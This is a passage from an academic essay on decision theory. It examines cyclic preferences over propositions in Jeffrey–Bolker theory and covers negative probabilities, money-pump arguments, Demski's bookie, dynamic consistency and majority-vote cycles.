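Φ(A,B) equals P(A)P(B)[des(A) − des(B)], the difference in desirability weighted by both probabilities. This has the same form as weighted utility, with V as the utility and P as the weight. In Nakamura's example a negative weight produced a cycle, which raises the question of what happens here when P can be negative.

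We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin to the point (V, P). V and P both add over exclusive propositions, so if A and B are exclusive, we get the arrow for "A or B" by placing their arrows end to end. As long as P is positive, every arrow points upwards, and the more desirable propositions lean further to the right. A ≻ B means that the shorter turn from A's arrow to B's is anticlockwise.

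Abram Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, which credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, uses arrows like these to show how probability and desirability can be exchanged for each other. A traveller can take the left or the right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The four combinations of world and path start out equally probable. If we turn all four arrows clockwise by the same angle and rescale them so that the probabilities add up to one, the combinations get new probabilities and desirabilities.

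| | P | des | P after 30° | des after 30° | P after 60° | des after 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 | −0.18 | −3.73 |
| Village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 | 0.03 | 16.66 |
| Swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The 30° turn is one of the transformations that Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows. It keeps the order of preference, although the traveller now seems to regard taking the left path as evidence that she is in Right World. After a 60° turn, the golden city has a negative probability, and dividing V by P makes it look like the worst of the four. But turning all the arrows together doesn't change the angles between them, so the sign of Φ stays the same for every pair, and the rule that uses Φ still ranks the golden city first.

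One commenter on the post asked why probabilities should not be negative. In the traveller's case a negative probability is harmless, because we can turn the arrows back. We can do this whenever all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some line through the origin, since the direction perpendicular to that line can serve as probability. If there is more than one such line, more than one probability fits the preferences. Cycles are possible only when there is no such line.

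The arrows also suggest an answer to a question Bolker asked decision theorists. His proof uses a measure Jₓ for each preference level x, but the ranking depends only on the zeros of these measures, and he asked what their other values mean. Replacing the first proposition in Φ with the arrow (x, 1) gives Jₓ(A) = xP(A) − V(A). Jₓ(A) therefore measures how strongly the agent prefers something at level x to A, weighted by the probability of A.

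### A cycle of arrows

Now suppose that the three propositions about coffee have the arrows

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, −1).

Then Φ(a,b), Φ(b,c) and Φ(c,a) are all 1, so a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a. Suppose also that we can divide each proposition in any proportion, using details the coffee drinker doesn't care about, and that its arrow divides in the same proportion. A proposition made up of fractions α, β and γ of a, b and c then has the arrow (α − γ, β − γ). To get a complete, atomless algebra, we can represent a, b and c by three line segments of length one and ignore differences of length zero.

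**Averaging** holds. Φ adds over exclusive propositions in each of its two places, and Φ(A,A) is always zero. So if A and B exclude each other,

Φ(A, A or B) = Φ(A,A) + Φ(A,B) = Φ(A,B),

and Φ(A or B, B) = Φ(A,B) in the same way. If A ≻ B, the disjunction therefore ranks below A and above B, and if A ~ B it is indifferent to both.

**Impartiality** holds too. Suppose that A ~ B, that C is not indifferent to A, and that (A or C) ~ (B or C).

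1. A's arrow is not zero, because a proposition with a zero arrow is indifferent to everything, including C.
2. Φ(A,B) = 0, so the two arrows lie on one line through the origin, and B's arrow is k times A's for some number k.
3. Φ(A or C, B or C) = Φ(A,C) − Φ(B,C) = (1 − k)Φ(A,C). This is zero by assumption, but Φ(A,C) is not, so k = 1.
4. A and B therefore have the same arrow. Combining either with any D gives the same result, so (A or D) ~ (B or D).

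**Continuity** holds because, when a sequence grows or shrinks towards A, the arrows of its members approach A's arrow. So if Φ(B,A) and Φ(A,C) are positive, they remain positive when a late enough member of the sequence replaces A.

So all the axioms hold except transitivity, but no probability fits the preferences. Suppose we divide a, b and c into three equal parts each, and let Z₁ be "a₁ or b₁ or c₁". Its arrow is (1/3, 0) + (0, 1/3) + (−1/3, −1/3), which is zero. Then "a₂ or b₂", "a₃ or b₂" and "a₃ or Z₁ or b₂" all have the same arrow. According to the test for equal probability, with b₂ as the third proposition, a₂ is therefore as probable as a₃ and also as probable as "a₃ or Z₁", so Z₁ has probability zero. By the same argument, so do Z₂ and Z₃, the propositions made from the second and third parts. But one of the three must be true, so their probabilities have to add up to one.

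The test still gives the same answer whatever third proposition we use, but the quantity it measures can no longer be a probability.

The problem arises only for propositions that are compatible with each of a, b and c. If the coffee drinker learned that any one of a, b and c was false, and kept her ranking of the propositions that were still possible, the remaining arrows would all lie on one side of a line and her preferences would be coherent.

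Her preferences are also odd in that she regards no proposition as good or bad news, even though she would rather learn a than b. Learning the necessary proposition T is learning nothing, and she is indifferent between T and every other proposition because T's arrow is a + b + c, which is zero. She is also indifferent between every proposition and its negation. For example, the arrow for "not a" is (−1, 0), directly opposite the arrow for a.

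Changing the numbers may move T, but it doesn't get rid of the oddity. For any three arrows in the plane,

Φ(b,c)·a + Φ(c,a)·b + Φ(a,b)·c = 0.

If a, b and c are mutually exclusive and form a preference cycle, all three coefficients are positive. We can then take portions of a, b and c in proportion to their coefficients, and the agent will be indifferent between the disjunction of these portions and anything else. This disjunction corresponds to the unbeaten lottery in SSB theory, which has the same proportions.

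### Keeping the probabilities

Negative probabilities are hard to interpret, so we might prefer to keep P positive and put the cycle into the margins instead. Suppose φ(x,y) is the agent's preference margin for world x over world y. We can compare propositions by averaging over pairs of worlds, as SSB theory averages over pairs of outcomes:

Φ(A,B) = Σ P(x)P(y)φ(x,y),

where x runs over the worlds of A and y over those of B. (In an atomless algebra the sum becomes an integral.) If φ(x,y) is a difference of utilities, this is Jeffrey's theory again. Averaging holds in general, because the earlier proof used only the facts that Φ adds over exclusive propositions and that Φ(A,A) is zero. Continuity holds if the margins are bounded.

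Impartiality can fail. Take four exclusive propositions, each divisible as before, with these probabilities and margins:

| | Probability | Margin over C | Margin over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The margin between A and B is also zero, so A ~ B. Then

Φ(A or C, B or C) = Φ(A,C) − Φ(B,C) = 0.1 × 0.35 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.35 × 1 = 0,

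Φ(A or D, B or D) = Φ(A,D) − Φ(B,D) = 0.1 × 0.35 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.35 × 1 = −0.035.

Under the test, A and B are equally probable when the third proposition is C but not when it is D, because the agent prefers "B or D" to "A or D".

The four propositions do not form a cycle themselves, but some of their disjunctions do. Let C₁ be a part of C with probability 0.1, and let D₁ and D₂ be parts of D with probabilities 0.15 and 0.25. Call "A or C₁" X, "B or D₂" Y, and "A or D₁" W. Leaving out the terms that are zero,

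- Φ(X,Y) = Φ(A,D₂) − Φ(B,C₁) = 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.005,
- Φ(Y,W) = Φ(B,D₁) − Φ(A,D₂) = 0.03 − 0.025 = 0.005,
- Φ(W,X) = Φ(A,C₁) − Φ(A,D₁) = 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005.

So X ≻ Y ≻ W ≻ X.

We might hope to recover P from such preferences by some cleverer test. No test can do it, because the preferences depend only on the products P(x)P(y)φ(x,y). If we change the probabilities, we can always adjust the margins to keep the products as they were. Here is another description of the same agent:

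| | Probability | Margin over C | Margin over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the first description she thinks B is twice as likely as A, and in the second she thinks they are equally likely. Every preference between propositions is the same in both, and any other positive probabilities for the four could also describe these preferences. Jeffrey's theory has a limited version of this problem. It requires the margins between worlds to be differences of utilities, which rules out most changes of probability and leaves only those in Bolker's uniqueness theorem.

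The coffee drinker's arrows fit this pattern too. We can reproduce her preferences by giving each cup a probability of 1/3 and making every margin in the cycle 1, but probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would also work with suitable margins. A commenter on Demski's post complained that a preference relation alone gives us no formal reason to call the denominator of V/P a probability. Bolker's axioms partly answer this complaint in the coherent case, but without transitivity it seems right.

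### What a cycle costs

In both constructions, the margins add over exclusive propositions. Suppose we require this in general. Suppose also that there are finitely many basic propositions, each divisible in any proportion, and that the agent's preferences between propositions depend only on how much of each basic proposition they contain. These assumptions have two consequences.

First, impartiality holds only if we can draw the propositions as arrows in a plane. In a plane, if A ~ B, the two arrows lie on one line, and one more comparison is enough to tell whether they are equally long. In more dimensions, the arrows can point in different directions even if A ~ B, and there is always a pair that passes the test with one choice of third proposition and fails it with another. Because Φ(B,A) = −Φ(A,B), the number of dimensions that affect the preferences is always even. The next case after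 two is therefore four, which is why the example above needed at least four basic propositions.

Second, arrows in a plane either all lie strictly on one side of some line, or some combination of them cancels out. In the first case, the agent has a probability and coherent preferences. In the second, the agent is indifferent between some proposition that could be true and every other proposition. A commenter on Demski's post makes nearly the same point, that requiring that only the impossible proposition have a zero arrow is roughly equivalent to requiring such a line, if the arrows can be divided finely enough.

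So an agent of this kind with cyclic preferences must either fail the impartiality test or be indifferent between some proposition and everything else. If we add an axiom that rules out such a proposition, averaging, impartiality and additive margins together imply transitivity. This result doesn't cover agents whose margins don't add, and there may be interesting theories of those.

In his 1998 talk, Bolker set the related task of finding all the relations that satisfy averaging. In the paper based on the talk, he defines an averaging relation without mentioning transitivity, and his existence theorem is that every such relation comes from a desirability function, given some continuity assumptions. Taken literally, that can't be right, because both constructions are continuous and satisfy averaging but have no desirability function. Bolker presumably took it for granted that the relation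 is an ordering, which Broome lists among the axioms.

Bolker was more interested in dropping impartiality, and in finding interesting examples where the measures Jₓ span three dimensions instead of two. It is easy to find *an* example. If R is another positive measure, then for each proposition A, Jₓ(A) = xP(A) + x³R(A) − V(A) increases with x and has one zero, so it defines a ranking that satisfies averaging. An agent with this ranking has transitive preferences but can fail the impartiality test.

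The coffee drinker's arrows depart from the standard theory in the opposite way. Her measures still span two dimensions, but no combination of them is positive for all three of a, b and c, so the positive measures have dimension zero. Bolker says this dimension must be one, which makes the probability unique, or two, which gives the fractional linear transformations.

Dropping transitivity does less damage to theories of lotteries and acts than to Jeffrey–Bolker theory. The probabilities in a lottery are given, and with acts we can attach the same two prizes to any event, which is why Fishburn and LaValle could recover probabilities from cyclic preferences. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent has preferences only between propositions, so we have to infer her beliefs and desires together from those preferences, and we rely heavily on transitivity to separate the two.

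One remedy is to obtain the beliefs separately, as Joyce (1999) does. His theorem is not about cycles, but the same separation would help here. Once we know P, each proposition corresponds to a lottery over the basic propositions, and SSB theory fixes the margins except for their unit. But we can then no longer derive the agent's beliefs from her preferences.

Another idea is to represent an agent with cyclic preferences by a set of permissible pairs of probability and desirability functions. *Revising incomplete attitudes* (Bradley 2009) does this for agents who haven't made up their minds, and uses the sets to model how they form opinions during deliberation and how they suspend or withdraw them. This works well for incomplete preferences but can't produce a cycle, at least if an agent prefers A to B only when every permissible pair ranks A above B. If every pair ranks A above B and B above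 C, then every pair ranks A above C. Adding pairs to the set can remove a preference but can't create a new one.

### Changing the logic instead

All of this keeps ordinary logic and changes the axioms about preference, but we could also change the logic. Bolker suggested replacing ordinary propositions with the subspaces used in quantum mechanics, where "A and (B or C)" need not be the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". Averaging still makes sense there, but he admits that he never came close to proving the theorems he had hoped for. Changing the logic in this way would change what an agent has preferences about, but it would not help with the question of cycles.

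In *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, Adrian Piper wants to show that a cycle is a contradiction in the ordinary logical sense. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, transitivity gives A ≻ C alongside C ≻ A. Piper points out that these two statements do not have the form "P and not P", and that adopting transitivity as an axiom only excludes cycles from the theory. Some people do choose in cycles, whereas a contradiction is never true.

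Robert Paul Wolff offered Piper a simple derivation: if A ≻ C means that A ⪰ C and not C ⪰ A, then a cycle together with transitivity implies both A ⪰ C and not A ⪰ C. Piper rejects this because it treats ⪰ as a relation between numbers, when on her view it expresses someone's attitude to a pair of alternatives. That seems too strict, because "She ranks A at least as high as C" is true or false whatever kind of attitude it reports. The derivation is therefore valid, but it shows only that a cycle contradicts transitivity. The coffee drinker's arrows prove that a cycle does not contradict itself, since they contain a cycle and satisfy the other axioms.

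Piper's own solution is a new notation that puts logical connectives inside the preference. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the next chapter of the same book, writes a cycle as

Pw(x.~y).Pw(y.~z).Pw(z.~x),

where Pw(x.~y) means roughly that the agent w prefers x and not y. Behind the notation is an account of what it takes to have a genuine preference. The agent has to apply one concept of ranking higher throughout, and while she compares two options she has to remember how they relate to the third. For such an agent, ranking A over B and B over C already amounts to ranking A over C. Piper grants that people may still choose in cycles, just as they may contradict themselves when they speak.

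*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, from Piper's first volume, observes that Jeffrey–Bolker theory uses "and", "or" and "not" to build the alternatives but does not apply them to the preference sign itself. This is true, and averaging is the closest the theory comes to connecting them to preference. But the new notation does not remove the coffee drinker's cycle. She will drink only one cup, so "one lump and not two" is the same proposition as "one lump". The account of genuine preference does rule out the cycle, but it includes transitivity from the start.

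Piper also discusses a woman called Gertrude, who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla for its sweetness, vanilla to coffee for its taste, and coffee to chocolate for its texture. According to Piper, the cycle is only apparent and arises because she has not ranked sweetness, taste and texture. Gertrude might do well to rank them, but we would still need a way to describe her preferences before she does.

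Transitivity and acyclicity are not logically equivalent if we read the terms in the usual way. Piper uses truth tables to argue that they are in *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, and repeats the claim in an article on the money pump. The coffee drinker who doesn't worry about sugar is a counterexample, since her preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle.

An online proposal for a preference logic starts from the opposite view, that people do have contradictory preferences and logic should allow for them. Suppose I want a painting in my office and also want not to have one. If wanting no painting implies that I don't want a painting, ordinary logic lets us derive any preference at all:

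1. I want a painting, so either I want a painting or I want to kill a puppy.
2. I want no painting, so it is not the case that I want a painting.
3. Therefore I want to kill a puppy.

The proposal gives up the rule used in the last step, which infers Y from "X or Y" and "not X". The rule is still reliable when someone's preferences are consistent, but it is no longer valid in every case. Logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything are called paraconsistent.

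A critic replied that such conflicts usually disappear once we say when, or under what conditions, the person has each preference. The proposer answered that he sometimes feels both at once, especially about aesthetic matters. Even if he is right, his conflict differs from a cycle, because each preference in the coffee drinker's cycle concerns a different pair of cups. Those preferences don't contradict one another, so we can describe them all in ordinary logic without deriving anything absurd.

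The same critic objected that the proposed logic compares a proposition only with its own negation, but most preferences are between different things. The coffee drinker's arrows make her indifferent between every proposition and its negation, so in this logic she has no preferences and her cycle does not appear. We could add preferences between different propositions, and if we also made transitivity a law, a paraconsistent logic would stop her cycle from implying everything. But we still could not work out from that logic how she ranks "one lump or two" against "three lumps". Her arrows for these two, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), point in opposite directions, so she is indifferent between them.

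## Whether a cycle over propositions can be exploited

A trader can't profit from the coffee drinker's cyclic preferences about news unless the drinker acts on them, and so far nothing implies that she will. Someone could have the same kind of cycle about tomorrow's weather, preferring news of rain to news of snow, snow to sun, and sun to rain. Nobody can sell her snow in place of sun, so she loses no money from the cycle.

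### From news to trades

To construct a money pump, we need propositions about what the agent does, such as "I accept the dean's offer". We also need to state the results as propositions that are true or false of a world, such as "I end up with contract A and have paid nothing", rather than "I hold contract A", which may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday.

We also need a proposition for the soured option. If the agent cares about money, "I end up with contract A and am $20 poorer" will do. If she doesn't, we can use averaging instead. When A ≻ B and B₁ is a small part of B, "A or B₁" ranks just below A and still above B. But the trader can offer her this only if he has a random device whose chances she accepts.

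Finally, we need a rule that links preference to choice. According to *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus 2021), Jeffrey suggested that we identify each option with the proposition that the agent takes it, and that a rational agent takes the most desirable option. An agent with cyclic preferences may have no most desirable option. But each offer in the upfront money pump is a choice between two things, so we can use a pairwise rule that she does X rather than Y if her margin for X over Y is positive.

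Causal decision theorists reject Jeffrey's rule because of cases like the twins. Jeffrey later added a requirement called ratifiability, which Skyrms (1990) discusses in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. Roughly, an option is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who assumes she has settled on it. The dispute matters less for the dean's contracts, because the professor gets whatever contract she chooses. It affects only what she can infer from her present choice about her later ones.

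Sobel's *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* (1997) separates preference from choice more sharply. It treats pairwise preferences as hypothetical choices, which can form a cycle even in a rational agent, and preferences proper as relations between actual valuations, which cannot. That is plausible if the agent values each proposition on its own, but the coffee drinker only compares propositions in pairs.

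### The upfront pump with propositions

Nobody seems to have published a version of the upfront pump for propositions, but we can construct one. Let A, B and C be the propositions that the professor ends up with each contract and has paid nothing, and let A⁻ be the proposition that she ends up with the first contract and has paid. Suppose her margins around the cycle are all 1 and that the payment lowers each of A's margins by 0.1:

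φ(A⁻,B) = 0.9, φ(A⁻,C) = −1.1, φ(A⁻,A) = −0.1.

The dean offers A⁻, then B, then C, and stops as soon as she accepts. "I refuse the first offer" is therefore the disjunction of B, C and A, and its place in her ranking depends on how likely she thinks each result is if she refuses. Write q(B), q(C) and q(A) for these probabilities. Leaving out a positive factor that doesn't affect the sign, her margin for paying over refusing is

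0.9q(B) − 1.1q(C) − 0.1q(A) = q(B) − q(C) − 0.1.

| | q(B) | q(C) | q(A) | Margin for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to take B | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Has no idea | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.1 |

She pays in the first case and refuses in the second. Her preference cycle is the same in both, so whether she pays the dean depends on her beliefs about herself.

Paying doesn't show that an agent's preferences are cyclic either. Suppose an agent has coherent preferences and assigns A, B, C and A⁻ desirabilities of 2, 1, 0 and 1.9. If she has no idea what she would do later, refusing has desirability 1, so she pays to stop herself from trading A away. The professor, with the same beliefs, does not pay. A payment counts against an agent's preferences only if she expects to act on them.

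The professor doesn't have to be certain that she will follow her preferences later. Suppose she thinks she will follow her preference at each later offer with probability t. If t is above 1/2, she thinks that after refusing B she would probably take C, so she prefers to take B. Then q(B) = t and q(C) = t(1 − t), and her margin for paying is t² − 0.1. This is more than 0.15, so she pays if she thinks she is more likely than not to follow her preferences.

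Jeffrey's theory does allow her one way to avoid paying. The probabilities are conditional on her refusing, and she might take refusing as evidence that she is steadfast. If that makes q(A) = 0.8 and the other two probabilities 0.1 each, her margin for paying is −0.1 and she refuses. She also refuses B, because she still thinks she will probably keep A. At the last offer she finds that she prefers C and takes it, so her belief that she was steadfast was false, though it kept her from paying.

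### An agent certain of her own choices

If the professor is certain that she would take B at the second offer, the proposition "I refuse all three offers and keep A" has probability zero. Jeffrey–Bolker theory ranks only propositions the agent thinks possible, so it does not rank this one. Yet the complaint against her is that she paid for what she could have kept for free, which relies on her preferring A to A⁻. If she is also certain that she will pay, refusing has probability zero too, and the theory no longer defines the probabilities from which we worked out her choice.

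She could therefore say that she gave up nothing, because she never saw any chance of keeping A. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a similar objection to the original pump, that the professor can't secure A at the first offer because she can't make her later self refuse the other contracts. Gustafsson replies that the argument is aimed at her preferences and not at her first choice, which is sensible given those preferences. Her cyclic preferences put A out of her reach. This is a good reply, but it works only if she prefers A to A⁻, and in this theory the certain agent no longer does.

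However, the defence helps very few agents. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of following her preference at each later offer thinks that, if she refused the first offer, she would keep A with probability 0.0001. That is enough for her to rank A, and she still pays. It would be odd if becoming certain made a foolish payment reasonable. Joyce's conditional probabilities, which remain defined when the condition has probability zero, would also let the certain agent make the comparison. So the difficulty seems to be a limitation of the theory and does little to excuse the agent.

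### Demski's bookie

Abram Demski's *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* instead tries to derive the axioms from the requirement that a hypothetical bookie who can trade directly in propositions cannot exploit the agent. The propositions may form any Boolean algebra, atomless or not. The agent must choose at least one proposition from any set, which builds in completeness.

Demski adds money, and contracts that each pay a fixed sum if a given proposition is true. The agent holds a prospect, which consists of a proposition, some money and a collection of contracts. In the first phase, the bookie offers her exchanges. She considers each offer in isolation, and the bookie chooses for her when she is indifferent. In the second phase, he tests propositions. If she holds "A or B" and A turns out true, she then holds A, and any contract on A pays out.

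More money is always better for her, any strict preference is worth paying something for, and enough money outweighs any preference. Demski argues that these assumptions place no extra restriction on what she prefers, because one can extend any preferences over propositions to prospects in this way, provided that some sums of money are infinitely large or small compared with others.

The bookie exploits her if she regrets every way the game could go and strictly regrets at least one. If she ends the first phase with the proposition she started with, she compares her result with what she would have had under the same test results. Otherwise, she has regrets only if every result she might have had by keeping her original prospect would have been at least as good. Demski needs the second rule because a trade can change what is true. Someone who pays a dollar to exchange A for "A and B" can't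 complain that she could have had both for free, since B might have been false.

The argument for transitivity is the standard money pump. The bookie chooses for the agent whenever she is indifferent, so the pump also works on the coffee drinker who is indifferent to small differences in sugar, without the extra premises that Gustafsson needed. A similar game shows that an agent's choices from larger sets must follow her pairwise preferences.

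Suppose she violates averaging by preferring "A or B" to both A and B. The bookie starts her with the better of the two, charges her to exchange it for "A or B", and then tests whether A is true. The test leaves her with either A or B, neither of which is better than what she started with, and she has paid for the exchange. If she instead likes "A or B" less than either, he starts her with it and charges her to exchange it for the worse of the two. Even without the charge, she is no better off than if she had kept "A or B" and he had tested A, whatever the result.

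Demski defines the probability of A as the value to the agent of a contract that pays $1 if A is true, and shows that these values must be non-negative, equal 1 for a necessary truth, and add up over exclusive propositions. If the agent valued a contract on "A or B" differently from a pair of contracts, one on each of the exclusive propositions A and B, the bookie could charge her for exchanging one for the other although they pay the same.

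Every possible proposition must also have positive probability. Someone who gave A probability zero would give away a contract that pays $1 if A is true, and would be a dollar worse off if it were. By this standard, the professor who is certain that she won't keep A is already making a mistake, though she could lose only in a case she considers impossible. Demski allows infinitely small probabilities, so she could be almost certain that she won't keep A and still rank A above A⁻.

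The post's proof of the last step, Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a disjunction, doesn't work as written. Suppose A is worth $10 to the agent, B is worth nothing, each has probability 1/4, and "A or B" is worth $4 instead of the $5 the formula requires. The bookie gives her a contract that costs her about $10 if A is true, then charges her a small fee to exchange it for one that costs her about $4 if either A or B is true. If A is true, the exchange leaves her better off, because she pays about $4 and the fee instead of about $10. This contradicts the post's claim that she is worse off whatever the tests show.

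A different game repairs the proof. Let N be "neither A nor B", and let the necessary proposition have a value of zero. For the values to average to zero, N must be worth −$5 if we count A and B separately, but −$4 if we count "A or B" as one proposition. Suppose N is worth −$5.

1. The bookie starts her with N and $5, which together are worth nothing to her.
2. He offers to exchange these for the necessary proposition and two contracts, one that costs her $4 if "A or B" is true and one that pays her $5 if N is true. His fee is 25 cents.
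3. The contracts are worth 50 cents to her, so she accepts.
4. He tests N. Whatever the result, she holds something worth 25 cents less than what she gave up.

Similar games work for other values of N, and Demski also proves the converse, that preferences with such probabilities and values can be extended to prospects in a way the bookie can't exploit.

The argument for transitivity matters most for the question about cycles, but it uses the weakest money pump in the literature. It assumes that the agent neither looks ahead nor remembers what she has given up, and Demski admits to being uneasy about this. The remaining arguments, at least those for averaging, don't show that the coffee drinker can be exploited either, because her preferences already satisfy averaging. Anyone who rejects the standard pump will therefore find no other objection to her cycle among these arguments.

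A comment under the post mentions John Quiggin's *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, where the bookie must keep all his earlier offers open. That rule blocks the money pump used to argue for transitivity, though other pumps still limit what the agent can prefer.

The contracts also attach the same prize to any proposition, a method that Savage's theory uses to measure probability and that Jeffrey had removed. The argument therefore never has to use the impartiality test. Demski accepts that the contracts are imaginary and that an agent may find them convincing only if they resemble situations she believes in. Another worry is that the argument makes many assumptions about money, and slightly different ones might have led to a different decision theory. Still, the post suggests a reasonable interpretation of the result, which is that if an agent cares about one thing independently of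 everything else, as people sometimes care about money, its orderly structure spreads to her other preferences.

### Coherent agents who abandon their plans

Agents with coherent preferences can also choose inconsistently over time. An agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever she finds a plan acceptable at the start, she still finds the rest of it acceptable at every later point it can lead to. To apply this to Jeffrey's theory, we have to treat each plan as a proposition, and one natural choice is the disjunction of the results it could lead to. Rothfus argued in *Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision* (2020) that if plans are treated this way, an agent who maximises desirability can be dynamically inconsistent.

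For example, a walker will hear tomorrow whether it is raining and then decide what to do. She is a creature of habit.

| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and she stays at home | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rain, and she visits a museum | 0.48 | 1 |
| Dry, and she walks by the river | 0.48 | 10 |
| Dry, and she climbs the hill | 0.02 | 11 |

The plan "home if it rains, river if it's dry" has desirability (0 + 4.8)/0.5 = 9.6, and "museum if it rains, hill if it's dry" has desirability (0.48 + 0.22)/0.5 = 1.4. The other two plans each have desirability 5.5. So she prefers the first plan, but she will abandon it whatever the weather, because she prefers the museum to home when it rains and the hill to the river when it's dry. The first plan ranks highest only because it is good news about the weather. She hardly ever stays at home, so if one of the plan's two outcomes occurs, it is almost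 certainly the river in dry weather.

According to Huttegger and Rothfus, dynamic inconsistency typically lets someone exploit the agent, for instance by charging her to commit herself to a plan. The walker may be safe from this, because her inconsistency comes from treating a plan as a report of what happens. If she learns nothing about the weather by committing herself, the proposition that she commits to home or river has desirability 5, and the proposition that she commits to museum or hill has desirability 6.

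Huttegger and Rothfus avoid it by using conditionals that Richard Bradley added to Jeffrey's theory. They treat a plan as a conjunction of conditionals such as "if it rains, I visit the museum", and assume two things about how an agent values them:

- She ranks "if X, then Y" at least as high as "if X, then Z" exactly when she ranks "X and Y" at least as high as "X and Z".
- If exactly one of several conditions will hold, the desirability of the whole plan is the sum of the desirabilities of its conditionals.

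If the best plan contained an inferior conditional for rain, she could improve the plan by replacing that conditional. So the best plan contains the best conditional for each kind of weather. By the first assumption, she will still want to follow this plan once she knows the weather, so under these assumptions desirability maximisation is dynamically consistent.

This doesn't help the professor, because in the upfront pump she learns nothing about the world between offers. Rothfus proved that if agents have coherent preferences, their own choices never change how two plans compare, since a plan already includes those choices. The professor's comparisons don't change either. She prefers C to A at the start and still does at the last offer. If she planned to keep A, B may have been her reason for not aiming at C, and she abandons the plan because B is no longer available.

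Causal decision theorists face a separate problem. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses an example of Arif Ahmed's with two boxes, an open one that is empty and a closed one. A very reliable predictor has put $100 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box. You take one box or both, and then you bet on whether the prediction was right.

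| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage, you will bet that the prediction was right. Knowing this, you may take one box if you are confident that the predictor expected you to. But taking both boxes and betting the other way would have paid $50 more in either column. If you take both boxes instead, doing the opposite at both stages would also have paid $50 more.

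Schwarz defends the causal decision theorist by arguing that you control only your present choice and should treat your later choices like those of another person. On this view, a better combination of choices is irrelevant if you can't bring it about. An agent who follows Jeffrey's rule faces no conflict here between individual choices and the better combination, because taking one box and betting that the prediction was right is also the best news of the four combinations.

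Dmitri Gallow gives a case that looks more like a money pump in a comment on a second post by Schwarz, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. A predictor has left empty the box she expects you to end up with, put $100 in the box you could exchange that one for, and put an invoice for $100 in the third.

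Suppose you choose A. If the predictor expected A, then B contains $100 and A contains nothing. If she expected B, then B contains nothing and A contains an invoice for $100 that you must pay. In both cases B is worth $100 more, so if you are a causal decision theorist, you pay $60 to switch. But if the predictor is reliable, B is empty and you have lost $60. Someone who follows Jeffrey's rule keeps A, because keeping it is news of $0 and switching is news of −$60. You want only money, and that preference is not cyclic. Someone without cyclic preferences can therefore make a payment like the professor's because of the rule they use to choose.

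### A taste for going round

A more radical defense is that the professor may like trading contracts and prefer a whole history in which she goes from A to C to B and back to A. If so, she got what she wanted for her $60, and her preferences between histories may be coherent.

This objection arose in the online discussion of *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post that starts from diagrams with arrows showing preferences between states of the world. One participant held that preferences are, strictly speaking, between complete histories of the universe. Another replied that money pumps would then make no sense, and that decision theory would have little to do with decisions, since nobody chooses between complete histories.

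Propositions offer an intermediate option, because they can describe part of a history. In Bolker's atomless algebra, they never describe a whole one. Suppose someone prefers a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays a dollar to change every Saturday and Monday. She isn't a money pump, because she gets what she wants on each day. But suppose that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. If she has a ticket for a red shirt, a trader can exchange it for a yellow ticket, then a green one, and then charge her a dollar for the red one. On Monday she will wear a red shirt, as she would have without trading, but she will have a dollar less.

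The professor can also repeat her earlier reply that she doesn't prefer "A⁻ when I could have kept A" to B. This proposition is different from A⁻, and no Jeffrey–Bolker axiom requires her to treat the two alike. To require that, we would need a further principle, such as Gustafsson's rule about when two outcomes count as the same.

We can still find out whether she enjoys trading. "I keep A and never trade" and "I trade three times, end up with A and am $60 poorer" are both propositions, so if she thinks both are possible, we can ask which she would rather learn. If she would rather learn that she trades, she has paid the dean for something she enjoys; if she would rather learn that she keeps A, she has lost $60 by her own standards. Someone who does enjoy trading in a circle may have other cyclic preferences that a trader can exploit, including preferences about when and how often to do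 so.

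## Cycles that arise from combining coherent preferences

An agent can have cyclic preferences even if each of its parts is coherent. Suppose three people with coherent preferences over propositions form a committee and decide by majority vote. They value a, b and c as the three selves did in the example of coalitional multi-utility theory:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
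| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A majority vote on each pair again gives the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a. The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles like this in 1785. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same three rankings, counts each preference as 1 or −1, and averages over the voters. The resulting margins are one third of the coffee drinker's original margins.

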